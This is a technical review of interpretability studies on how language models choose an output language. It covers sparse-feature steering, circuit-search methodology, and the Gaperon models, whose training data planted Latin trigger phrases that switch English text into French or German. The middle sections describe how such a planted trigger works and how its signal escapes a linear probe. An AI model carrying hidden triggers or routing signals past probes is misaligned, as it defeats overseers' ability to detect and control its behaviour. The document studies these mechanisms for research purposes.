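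The researchers then tried to produce the switch with hand-checked features, usually three to seven per layer. They removed features linked to the original target language, added features linked to English, or did both. English output stayed at 0–5%, the same as without an intervention, compared with 76–97% for whole vectors and the single direction. Using up to 100 features, a smaller autoencoder or four times the strength didn't help. Adding the best-fitting combination of 50 features would be a more direct test, because we might learn more about the missing part of the direction if it failed.

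The features were still of some use, however. The researchers separated those active in at least 90% of a pair's sentences from those specific to individual sentences, and subtracted the sentence-specific ones from the vector they were copying. At layer 16, this preserved or improved the switch to English, with 60–91% of outputs in English, compared with 39–91% when they copied the full vector and 10–79% when they subtracted an equal amount of random features instead. From layer 17 onwards, where content begins to transfer, subtracting the sentence-specific features made translations worse than copying the full vector did.

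The autoencoder could therefore separate some content from language, even though no small set of features could switch the language. The remainder after the subtraction included both the common features and the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the language signal could be spread thinly over many features, or part of it could be in the error.

The failure also applies to changes at one layer and one position. Saha and colleagues reported that pushing selected features over a block of layers in Llama-3 8B did move the model towards Hindi or Spanish. Their experiment used a different model and chose features differently, but it leaves open the possibility that a broader sparse intervention could work.

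For related languages, by contrast, 50 features at layers 24–25 capture almost all of the direction that separates Swedish from Norwegian Nynorsk, or Russian from Ukrainian, yet changing those features didn't change the output language. In the patching experiments, copying the whole vector hardly worked either, so the failure isn't specific to sparse features.

A direction can be easy to describe in terms of features even if the model doesn't use it to choose a language at that position. For example, prompts for Swedish and Nynorsk contain different language names, so some of the features could represent the name in the prompt. Later layers can also attend to the label and the examples at other positions.

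The other two models show how much depends on the quality of the autoencoder. Reconstruction fidelity is 1 minus the length of the error divided by the length of the original vector:

| Model | Reconstruction fidelity | English output with whole-vector donors | With sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.90–0.96 | 76–97% | 0–5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45–0.73 | 50–79% | About 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26–0.55 | – | Not tested |

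The result in Qwen matches the one in Gemma, but the autoencoder misses so much of the vector that this alone could explain the failure. In Llama, the researchers found no feature exclusive to one language and didn't attempt the switch.

### What the replacement leaves out

An autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well and still lose a language signal. If the vector has a length of 100 and the error has a length of 6, the fidelity is 0.94. A difference between French and English with a length of 6 could disappear in that error without lowering the score much. Attribution graphs keep the error as separate nodes, which shows how large it is, but nobody can tell what those nodes represent.

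*Tracing Multilingual Representations* reports a replacement score of 0.75–0.8, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the influence on the output passed through error nodes. The transcoders were also trained on sequences of only 16 tokens. If a model tracks its input language differently over a long document, such as one that changes language halfway through, these features may miss it.

The frozen attention patterns matter more for the early layers. In the French sentence, attention heads must have moved information about the language from earlier words to the final quotation mark. An attribution graph can include an edge from *Le* to a French feature at the quotation mark, but that edge is calculated with the attention to *Le* held fixed. It also combines the routes through all the heads, so it doesn't show which head carried the information.

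A language feature could also act by changing where a head attends, but the graph would have no edge for that effect. Lindsey and colleagues found this problem in their own French example, where the antonym features seem to help turn "small" into "large" by changing where heads attend. The problem may be worse for translation prompts, because heads would match the final language label with earlier ones through queries and keys, which their method freezes.

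Interventions on the real model catch some of these omissions, but some are more informative than others. When Lindsey and colleagues hold features at changed values up to a chosen layer, the direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. After that layer, the model can depart from the graph, either because a mechanism the graph missed outweighs the predicted effect or because a chain of several steps in the graph doesn't exist in the real model. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the output.

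A researcher could combine the two methods to find out what determines which words a head attends to. They could use the graph to identify early features that may matter for French, then use path patching to send the features' changed output only to the query or key of a later head. If the head stopped attending to French words and the output language changed, the result would show that these features affect where the head attends, a step the graph leaves out.

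## Models with a planted language switch

Ordinary French text contains so many clues to its language that a researcher can't know in advance which ones a model uses. The developers of the Gaperon models, at the French research institute Inria, planted an additional cue in the training data. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, of which 54–65% were English, 24–39% French and 8–14% code. The developers mixed in English passages that changed language after a fixed phrase of three Latin words. One phrase always led to French and another to German.

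The change could come in the middle of a sentence. In one passage, English text about machines that brew drinks breaks off at the German phrase and continues with *Heißgetränke* ("hot drinks"). There were 25,600 such passages for each phrase, and each appeared once during training. Godey and colleagues then added the phrases to 1,000 new English documents and measured how often the models switched:

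| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 16 | 512 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 1,280 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These prompts separate the input language from the output language. Apart from the phrase, the input is all English, but the model is about to write French. The experimenter can also replace the phrase with a false one of the same length, which changes the input much less than translating the whole passage would.

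### Where the phrase becomes a signal

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made ten false phrases for each real one, matching the number of tokens in each word. They cut 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words, added a phrase, and measured the log probability of the first token of the translated continuation. To find where the model recognises the phrase, they copied the residual stream from a run with the real phrase into a run with a false one, one layer and one phrase token at a time.

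The signal was fully formed at the last token of the phrase within the first 7.5–25% of the layers. In the 8B model, it formed within the first 7.5–12.5% of the layers for both phrases, and in the 24B model within the first 4–7 of 40 layers (10–18%). Lasnier and colleagues suggest that recognising the phrase takes a roughly fixed number of layers, regardless of model size. The smallest model was an exception for German, where the signal first formed at the end of the phrase's first word and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16, counting from 0 (81%).

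*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* looked more closely at how the signal reaches the last token, in the 8B model and for French only. In this setting, the phrase has nine tokens, three per word. The main measure was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Its median was 5.5 with the phrase and −0.7 without it. The researchers replaced the phrase's embeddings with random noise and then restored parts of the original run.

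Restoring the vectors at all nine token positions recovered nearly the whole effect from layer 0 onward. Restoring only the last position recovered little in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4–5 (16–19% of the model's depth). So attention heads must have moved information from the other eight tokens to the last position, mostly in layers 3–7 (13–25%).

No single head restored much of the effect. Among the 128 heads in layers 3–6 (13–22%), the strongest restored only 2–3%. The top ten together restored 20–25%, which leaves at least three quarters of the effect unexplained, although the study describes it as spread over about ten heads. Other heads may account for some of the rest. The method may also underestimate each head's contribution. If the model needs several pieces of the phrase at once, restoring one piece while the rest remain noise will achieve little.

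The order of the three words matters little unless it is completely reversed. The original order produced the switch 98.9% of the time, four of the five other orders produced it 96–97% of the time, and complete reversal reduced it to 69.8%. Scrambling the nine tokens had a much larger effect, with 12% of the scrambled prompts favouring French, compared with 98% of those with the intact phrase. The study therefore suggests that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together. Models also assemble ordinary words at about this depth, so these early heads may be recognising Latin words, and their output may not yet contain anything about French.

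The exact depth depends on what replaces the phrase. At layer 3 (13%), restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect when the rest of the phrase was noise, but 47% when it was common English words. Noise probably disrupted the heads that still had to combine the words. This may be why Lasnier and colleagues, who used false phrases instead of noise, found the signal slightly earlier in the same model.

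### Heads shared with ordinary text

To see what the model does with the signal, Lasnier and colleagues searched for two groups of attention heads. In the first search, they compared runs with real and false phrases. In the second, they used no phrase and compared passages in French with the same passages in English, measuring the probability of a French continuation after each. In both searches, they replaced one head's output with its average over the runs that favoured French, so a head could score well only if it carried something common to many passages. They repeated the second search with German, Italian and Spanish.

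On ordinary text, the most important heads were mostly in later layers. In the 8B model, they included head 17 in layer 27 (88%) and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30 (97%). Italian and Spanish had no planted phrase but shared many of the heads with French and German, so the planting alone can't explain these heads.

The heads that responded to the phrases overlapped with these. The table gives the Jaccard index for the top ten heads in each search, and the number of heads in common that it implies:

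| Top-ten lists compared | Jaccard index | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary languages, 8B | 0.33–0.66 | 5–8 |
| French phrase and ordinary French, 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| German phrase and ordinary German, 8B | 0.43 | 6 |
| Either phrase and its language, all three models | 0.18–0.43 | 3–6 |
| French phrase and German phrase, 1.5B | 0.18 | 3 |
| French phrase and German phrase, 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
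| French phrase and German phrase, 24B | 0.43 | 6 |

The first version of the paper reported a maximum overlap of 0.66 between a phrase and its language, but the ICML version lowered this to 0.43. Even an overlap of 0.18 is far above what would be expected for randomly chosen heads, which is about 0.01 in the smallest model and lower in the other two.

But comparing against random heads is a weak test, because some heads matter for many tasks, as Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium. Such heads could appear on both lists without having anything to do with language. A search on an unrelated property of the text would show how much overlap they produce.

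Lasnier and colleagues found better evidence in the heads' outputs. For each model, they took the head that featured most strongly in both searches and compared its average output after a phrase with that on ordinary text. Within a language, the cosine similarity was 0.37–0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German, it was much closer to zero. So the head's output is similar after the French phrase and after French text, but different for German. A head that was merely important for every prediction wouldn't be expected to show this pattern.

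Disabling the shared heads had less uniform effects. For German, it raised perplexity in all three models, both with the phrase and on ordinary text. For French, it barely changed perplexity in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think that training on so much French gave the models other ways to produce it. So the 8B model's switch to French, the only case both studies examined, uses the shared heads but doesn't seem to depend on them.

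The effects of individual heads were also small. On the heat maps for French in the 8B model, the scale for single heads in the phrase search reaches about 0.3 in log probability, a gain that makes the French token 1.35 times as probable. The scale for copying the whole vector reaches about 4, which makes the token about 55 times as probable.

### A signal that a French probe misses

The signal for French is hard to see between the early heads and the end of the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish 30 French sentences from their English translations. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. After the planted phrase, however, they classified the last token as English in layers 17–26 (56–84%), and classified it as French with high confidence again only at the last layer.

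The signal was still there, because corrupting the last token at any of these layers prevented the switch. The study concludes that it travels in a subspace orthogonal, or at right angles, to the natural French direction. If the phrase adds a vector $s$ to the activation $h$, the probe's log odds for French become

$$w \cdot (h + s) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot s$$

where $w$ is the language direction. When $s$ is orthogonal to $w$, the last term is zero and the probe doesn't respond to the phrase at all.

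However, a probe can miss a signal that isn't orthogonal. Suppose that the log odds are −8 for typical English text and +8 for typical French text, and that the phrase adds 3. The phrase moves the vector almost a fifth of the way to French, but the log odds are still −5, so the probe gives French a probability of only 0.7%. Comparing the log odds after real and false phrases would reveal the movement.

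The researchers also tried to measure the angle directly, with less success. They calculated the difference between each French sentence and its translation, but the 30 differences pointed the same way only in layers 0–5 (3–19%). In layers 16–29 (53–94%), where the signal is best hidden, there was no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the probes and interventions instead.

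A simpler explanation of the probe results is that the probes learned to detect the input language, not the output language. They were trained on sentences where the two were the same. After the phrase, the input is English and only the output is French, so a probe that detects the input language would correctly classify the text as English. To detect the output language, the researchers could train a probe on translation prompts, where the output language varies independently of the input. If that probe also failed, the claim that the phrase uses an unusual code would be much stronger.

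A probe trained on runs with real and false phrases would probably find the signal, since the vector must differ between the two kinds of run. But only someone who already knew about the phrase could train the probe.

### Everything through one position

To test whether the signal takes any other route, the researchers ran the model with the phrase and, one layer at a time, replaced the last token's vector with one from a corrupted run. When they used noise for the corruption, the replacement removed more than 100% of the effect at every layer, so the model favoured French even less than in the fully corrupted run. Noise often damaged the model more generally, and 6 of 10 sample outputs contained repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense. When they used common English words instead, the replacement removed about 95% of the effect at the layers they tested.

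This result is unsurprising in the late layers, because the model calculates its next word from the last token. The early replacement at layer 5 (19%) is more informative, because later heads could still have read the phrase from the other eight tokens but recovered very little of the signal.

The models may also take in some information from the phrase in later layers. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 (56%) brought back 22% of the effect on average, but this varied a lot between prompts. Blocking attention to the phrase also weakened the switch when the block extended back to layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues had found that head 26 in this layer was important for both the French and the German phrase. The layer's role remains unclear, however, because disabling its heads one at a time didn't reliably stop the switch.

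The MLP in the last layer made the largest single contribution, restoring about 63% of the effect. According to the study, this MLP treats the planted signal and ordinary French alike, but the researchers measured its contribution only for the planted phrase.

### How shared heads can read a separate direction

One study finds the phrase in the model's ordinary language heads, and the other finds its signal outside the ordinary language direction. These findings are compatible because signals in different directions can use the same head. Each head in the 8B model compresses a vector of 4,096 numbers into 128 before writing its output, so many different inputs produce the same result.

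Let $u$ be the direction for ordinary French and $s$ the direction for the planted signal. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal. Suppose that a head writes

$$o(x) = \left((u + s) \cdot x\right) v$$

where $v$ is an output that promotes French words. If $x = u$, the head writes $v$. If $x = s$, it also writes $v$. A probe along $u$ would give 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, even though the head treats them identically.

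The layer positions fit this explanation fairly well. The probes predict "English" up to layer 26, and the most important shared head is in layer 27. Heads from layer 27 onward could convert the hidden signal into the form that ordinary French takes, and the last MLP could use their output to raise the scores of French words. The language heads and late MLPs in Qwen3-VL-8B seem to have the same two roles.

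The evidence for the middle of this account is incomplete, though. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports no substantial contribution from attention in layers 27 or 30, and disabling the shared heads barely affected French. The last MLP may mostly read the hidden signal directly, with the shared heads as a minor second route. Neither study traced these routes separately, but path patching could do so and settle the question. A researcher would take the difference between the real and false phrases at about layer 20, send it only to the values of head 17 in layer 27, and then send that head's changed output only to the last MLP.

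### From the phrase to ordinary French

The planted phrase is better evidence of how a model produces a language than of how it recognises one. The early heads respond to nine tokens that preceded French text 25,600 times in the model's training data. Gaperon therefore recognises a memorised phrase at 7.5–25% of its depth, but it might need fewer or more layers to recognise ordinary French.

Ordinary text also seems to contain more redundant clues to its language. Overwriting the last token at layer 8 of 36 (22%) in Qwen3-VL-8B didn't change the language of its answers. In Gaperon, a similar overwrite at a similar depth removed nearly all of the switch. The models and tasks differ, but one would expect this difference if a question contains many clues to its language and the planted prompt only one.

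The mechanism can be hard to study even when the switch works. The German phrase worked 98.3% of the time in the 8B model, but the patching results for German were too noisy to use in the more detailed study. Its researchers estimate that German made up less than 1% of the training text and suspect that the model doesn't know the language well enough for their measurements.

The phrase provides a check on searches for language heads. In the first quarter of the 8B model's layers, attention must move information about the phrase to the last token. But when Lasnier and colleagues ranked single heads by their effect on the switch, most of the heads with large effects were in the last third. The early movement of information was spread over so many heads that few had a large effect alone. Their search on ordinary text used the same ranking and also found mostly late heads, so it could have missed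 early heads that carry information about the input language.

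## How far a circuit claim about language can be trusted

Researchers could check a search for language heads against a known cause when they used Gaperon's planted phrase, but they can't do this with ordinary text. A claim that certain early heads recognise French depends on the choice of prompts, measures, cut-offs and controls. Several studies have tested how much these choices change the result. Most of them used tasks other than recognising a language, but the methods are the same.

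### How many parts the search may keep

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question about programming languages in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*. Code models tend to write Python when the prompt doesn't specify a language, and the researchers tested whether a small group of parts of the model is responsible. They ran 55 experiments on ten open models, with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives to Python.

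The main prompts pair a Python function with the same function in another language, such as Rust. Each prompt ends with a comment naming the language, so the model's next token must fit one language or the other. The measure is the total probability of tokens that begin Rust syntax minus that of tokens that begin Python syntax, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

The researchers ranked heads and MLPs by the effect of disabling each one and kept the top $k$. They then looked for a smaller set that would produce most of the shift towards Rust when they copied its activations from the Rust run into the Python run. A set counted as a specific circuit if it moved the measure towards Rust by significantly more than 30 random sets of the same size.

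Of the 15 combinations of base model and language, 1 produced such a circuit with $k = 12$ and 6 did with $k = 40$. An earlier version of the study used only $k = 12$ and concluded that the preference had no compact location.

The six circuits are not equally convincing. The Python and target-language prompts differed by about 1.6 on the measure, but four of the circuits changed it by less than 0.07. The other two changed it by 0.61 and 1.25. The circuits also varied in depth. Counting layers from 0, the Rust circuit in CodeLlama-7B was a single MLP in layer 9 of 32 (31% of the way through the model), while the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B consisted of MLPs in layers 22–24 of 28 (82–89%) and an attention head in the last layer.

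Some circuits had a significant effect in the wrong direction. For example, copying C# activations into a Python prompt made CodeLlama-7B favour Python even more. All five results of this kind came from searches that failed to narrow down the candidates and returned all of them. Kumar and colleagues found that the later parts in these sets caused most of the wrong-direction effect, probably because their activations didn't fit the new context.

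The threshold for including a component in a circuit can also favour one depth over another. *APP* (2025) describes an automatic form of path patching that sets a stricter threshold for components further from the receiver. This excludes weak contributors, but an early language head would need a larger effect than a late one to enter the same circuit.

### Prompts that force a choice

Changing the prompts affected the results even more than changing the size of the search. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their prompts with 128 pairs of naturally occurring functions, the difference between the languages fell from about 1.6 to less than 0.012. The models were the same, but they were rarely about to output any of the listed keywords at the point where a real function ended. None of the ten combinations tested this way produced a specific circuit.

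Translation prompts that end in *Français: "* force the model to choose between a French word and its English translation. In the middle of a French paragraph, the next token may be a comma or a number, and that choice may rarely arise. The size of an effect on prompts that force the choice is therefore weak evidence of how often the model needs the same heads in ordinary text.

### The measure and the corruption

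Patching results depend on both the contrast between the clean and corrupted prompts and the way a researcher corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared random noise with replacement tokens. On prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 of 48. When they swapped in another landmark instead, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of MLPs restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement tokens.

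The two methods also picked out different heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. They disagreed about a head in the first of the 12 layers, which normally helps by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. With noise, this attention largely disappeared, and the head appeared to harm the answer. Early heads receive the noisy embeddings almost directly, so noise may be particularly misleading in a search for early language heads. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave a more concentrated result than adding noise.

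Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss heads that suppress that answer. If a corrupted run gives *froid* a probability of 0.1%, a head that suppresses *froid* can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it may still change the logit difference substantially.

Later work shows that the logit difference alone isn't enough to tell whether heads matter for a task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) disabled five heads in OLMoE, an open model with about 1 billion active parameters, and tested it on the name task. The average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, but the share of prompts where the right name was the top prediction rose by 0.6 points.

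When Kumar and colleagues steered CodeLlama-7B towards C#, their measure rose from −0.69 to 0.35 at one steering strength, but the most likely next token still wasn't C# syntax. For natural languages, a claim is safer if researchers report both the logit difference and the language of the text the model then writes.

Testing a proposed circuit also requires choosing values for the parts outside it, usually zero or the average. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead verifies that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance for every value those parts could take over a continuous range of inputs near the original. This is a much stronger guarantee, but the range is unlikely to include inputs where English words replace French ones.

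### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose that early heads A and B both detect French, and that a later MLP promotes French words if it receives the signal from either one. The French-minus-English logit difference is 4 with the signal and −2 without it. Compare this with two other arrangements, one where only A carries the signal and one where sixty heads each contribute 0.1:

| Arrangement | A disabled | B disabled | Both disabled | Only A restored |
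|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A carries the signal | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Either A or B is enough | 4 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Sixty heads contribute equally | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 | −1.9 |

In the second row, two heads carry the whole signal. A researcher who disabled one head at a time would see almost no effect in either of the last two rows and might describe both signals as distributed. Disabling both heads, or restoring one in a run without the signal, distinguishes the two cases.

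In Gaperon, no single early head restored much of the effect. This rules out the possibility that two heads are each sufficient on their own, but the signal could still need several heads at once. In Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the early Chinese signal and the late language heads could replace each other.

Such redundancy can also involve whole groups of heads. In Pythia 1B, Xu disabled two groups on the name task. Disabling the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points, and disabling those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Disabling both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, rather than the 26 expected if the effects simply added up, and the model began to favor the wrong name.

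A backup head may also do little until another head is disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one in GPT-2 small that attends to the right name even in the intact model. It directly contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference, but this rises to 0.21 once the main name-copying heads are disabled. Researchers can find such heads without testing every pair (a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs) by disabling the main heads and then looking for others that have become more important. Gandikota and colleagues found their 64 additional Chinese heads this way.

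However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair comes from counterweights rather than backups. Counterweights oppose the main heads even in the intact model. For example, if a main head adds 3 to the logit difference and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, the total is 2. Disabling the main head also stops the counterweight's subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. The smaller drop makes it look as though another head has made up the missing point, but no head has taken over the main head's job.

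*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one at a time. Backup heads responded more strongly, and at the same time heads that suppress copied words weakened almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups didn't produce the same response. So a path patch along one connection may not activate a backup head that disabling the whole head would activate.

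### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also affects automatic searches that remove connections one by one. If either of two connections is enough on its own, the search can remove the first without harm and must then keep the second. A small change in the data could change which one it keeps.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much this matters in five Pythia models. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a fifth, mixed condition, and ran the search three times for each condition. This gave 75 circuits. The table gives the overlap between circuits as a Jaccard index:

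| Pythia model | Same band, new search | Different bands | Benefit that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, two searches within the same frequency band found circuits that overlapped by only 0.39. The overlap between circuits for rare and common words was almost as high, at 0.37, so it is weak evidence that the model copies them differently.

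The last column comes from a test of function. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that the search selected for only one band and added them to the connections common to all conditions. In the largest model, this improved accuracy on other bands 97% as much as on the band the connections were selected for. They call this mismatch between selection and function "phantom specialization". As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules. In those models, the same method did detect a difference in function.

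Lasnier and colleagues found an overlap of 0.33–0.66 between the top heads for two languages, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches for the same language overlap. Even a low overlap wouldn't show that the model handles the languages differently. The better test is whether the French circuit works on Spanish.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected head, including those the search rejected. In the 1.4B model, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Only the stricter score, which excludes the rejected connections, tests a claim about routes.

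Other differences between circuits do affect function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. Three of these pairs compared the name task with a version that used letters instead of names. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for subject–verb agreement circuits in GPT-2 small on 1,000 individual prompts. Circuits for prompts with the same template overlapped substantially, while those for different templates barely overlapped. On its own, that low overlap could be another difference that doesn't affect function.

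### Retrained models and small samples

Retraining the same architecture can also change which heads perform a task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture on the name task. The five were trained the same way except for the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices.

He and colleagues replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with their outputs on a prompt that called for the other name, then checked whether the answer changed. Reaching a success rate above 90% required three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. At a threshold of 95%, some of those five required two heads and others three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate on the task, so these differences could not be inferred from accuracy.

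These circuits cover only the last position. They leave out heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence, and an equivalent search for a language circuit would leave out early heads that gather information about the language at other positions.

The number of prompts also matters, because a search that compares hundreds of sets will find some that do well by luck. He et al. tested claims that were false by half a percentage point, for example that some set exceeds 90% when the best one reaches 89.5%. Reading the answer directly from the prompts gave a false positive 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

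They also worked out how much evidence a reliable claim needs. If a set succeeds at rate $\mu$, the threshold is $\tau$ and the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$, the minimum average number of interventions is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

Showing that a set's success rate exceeds $\tau = 0.9$ at significance level $\alpha = 0.05$ takes at least 180 interventions if the true rate is 95%, about 1,260 if it is 92%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. In practice, the tests took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum. Confirming a language head whose effect barely passes a cut-off therefore takes far more prompts than confirming one with an obvious effect.

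### Attention patterns that don't match function

Researchers sometimes identify a head's role from where it attends. Xu tested this in three models with about 1 billion active parameters, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, on four tasks. For each task, Xu selected heads that attended to the relevant words, replaced their outputs with averages and compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers. These are some of the results, as changes in accuracy in percentage points:

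| Model and task | Selected heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, give a later year | −69 | 0 |
| OLMoE, give the right name | −18 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 1B, give the right name | +7 | +3 |
| Pythia 1B, recall which city a person lives in | +37 | −8 |
| OLMo 1B, continue a sequence such as days of the week | −81 | −58 |

In the first two rows, attention was a good indicator of what the heads did. In the third, the selected heads attended to the right name, but the model did slightly better without them. The five heads in the fourth row were harmful, and four of them were mainly attention sinks. Evidence that a GPT-2 head broadcasts the first token's language would have to rule out the possibility that the head's attention is similarly misleading.

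The last row matters most for claims about early layers. All five heads were in the first of OLMo 1B's 16 layers, and disabling them left the model almost unable to do the task. But disabling five random heads in the same layer also lowered performance by 58 points on average (standard deviation 18 across random sets), because these heads process the input for almost everything the model does. A large drop in French after disabling early heads would likewise be weak evidence that they recognise French.

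Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, which is suspicious because Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues both found it almost perfect at this. Xu's prompts or code may differ from theirs in some important way, but the comparison with random heads is still a sound control.

### From artificial prompts to real passages

A head found on artificial prompts may do nothing on ordinary text. For example, a head that matches the label *Français* with earlier labels has nothing to match in a novel without such labels. Another head might detect a single French word in a list of numbers but have little influence in a paragraph where dozens of other words already indicate French. A head that relies on a cue at a fixed distance may miss it in a longer sentence.

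An artificial prompt can also leave out a mechanism that ordinary text uses. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a circuit that learns arbitrary labels from examples. The circuit also worked on natural categories, such as animals, as long as the labels were arbitrary. When the labels had a relevant meaning, the model relied heavily on components outside the circuit. Removing most of the MLPs outside the circuit increased the loss by 3.8 with meaningful labels, compared with 1.1 with symbols. A language circuit found with nonsense words might similarly be real but leave out the mechanism that recognises familiar French words.

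To test whether a circuit claim transfers to new text, a researcher would choose the heads using artificial prompts and then keep the list fixed. They would collect French passages not used in the search and mark places where the next word depends on the language, such as where *et* competes with "and". If the claim transfers, disabling the chosen heads should reduce the preference for French at those places more than disabling random heads from the same layers does. Disabling the chosen heads should also have little effect where the next token is a digit or a comma.

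*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a successful test of this kind for heads that continue repeated text. It identified four such heads in OLMoE on artificial sequences, then tested them on web text at places where a repetition predicted the next token. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as disabling random heads from the same layers. They clearly contribute on real text, although the test doesn't show that they are the only heads that do.

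Activations may transfer between sentence templates in only one direction. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), activations from more complicated templates controlled agreement in a simple template, but those from the simple template didn't work well in the others. The circuit also stopped working when the researchers inserted an adverb after the distracting noun. Heads found on short, artificial language prompts could be just as sensitive to format, so it is worth repeating the search on real passages and testing the heads found there on the artificial prompts.

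It also helps to check that the full model can do the new task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something alive. The circuits transferred well to some tasks but failed on another, and comparing them with the full model made it possible to tell whether the circuits or the model had failed.

### The case for limited claims

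A circuit can still be useful if it isn't unique and works only on some prompts. He and colleagues preregistered 223 claims about seven instruction-tuned models. Each claim was that a certain number of heads was enough to pass a given threshold on a given task, and they confirmed 220 of them. To prove such a claim, a researcher needs only one set of heads that works, even if others would work too. Proving that no smaller set is enough is much harder. For pairs of heads, it took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model.

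A partial circuit can also be useful for predicting how a model will behave. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified circuits on sums written in digits and measured whether models used them on sums written in words. If a model didn't use the circuit, it almost always failed on the new format. Using the circuit didn't guarantee success, so the method was better at predicting failure than success.

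Stated narrowly, Gandikota and colleagues' result is that patching 16 particular heads in Qwen3-VL-8B usually changes the language of its answers about simple pictures. This holds even if other heads can also change the language, and it is enough for someone who only wants to control the output language in similar prompts.

Such a claim is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the model recognises French. Several different sets of heads might produce the same switch, and the heads a researcher patches may not be the ones that normally cause it. A narrow scope makes the claim more reliable, but evidence about 16 heads on one kind of prompt doesn't provide a general explanation.

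### Tests for an early-layer language circuit

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of results. Patching the circuit restores the behaviour, disabling it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A claim that certain early heads carry a text's language should also pass more specific tests:

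1. Patching the heads changes the language of fluent text, as well as the logit difference.
2. The effect appears between languages with the same script, and prompts with different input and output languages show which of the two the heads carry.
3. At several circuit sizes, the heads have a much larger effect than random heads from the same layers.
4. Disabling them harms French more than other languages whose words the tokenizer splits about as often.
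5. Replacing tokens identifies the same heads as any search that used noise.
6. The researchers have looked for backups by disabling the heads together with others that become important in their absence.
7. Searches on new French prompts, and on retrained models if the claim is meant to be general, find heads that work equally well when exchanged with the original ones.
8. Without any further selection, the heads affect the choice of language in real passages.
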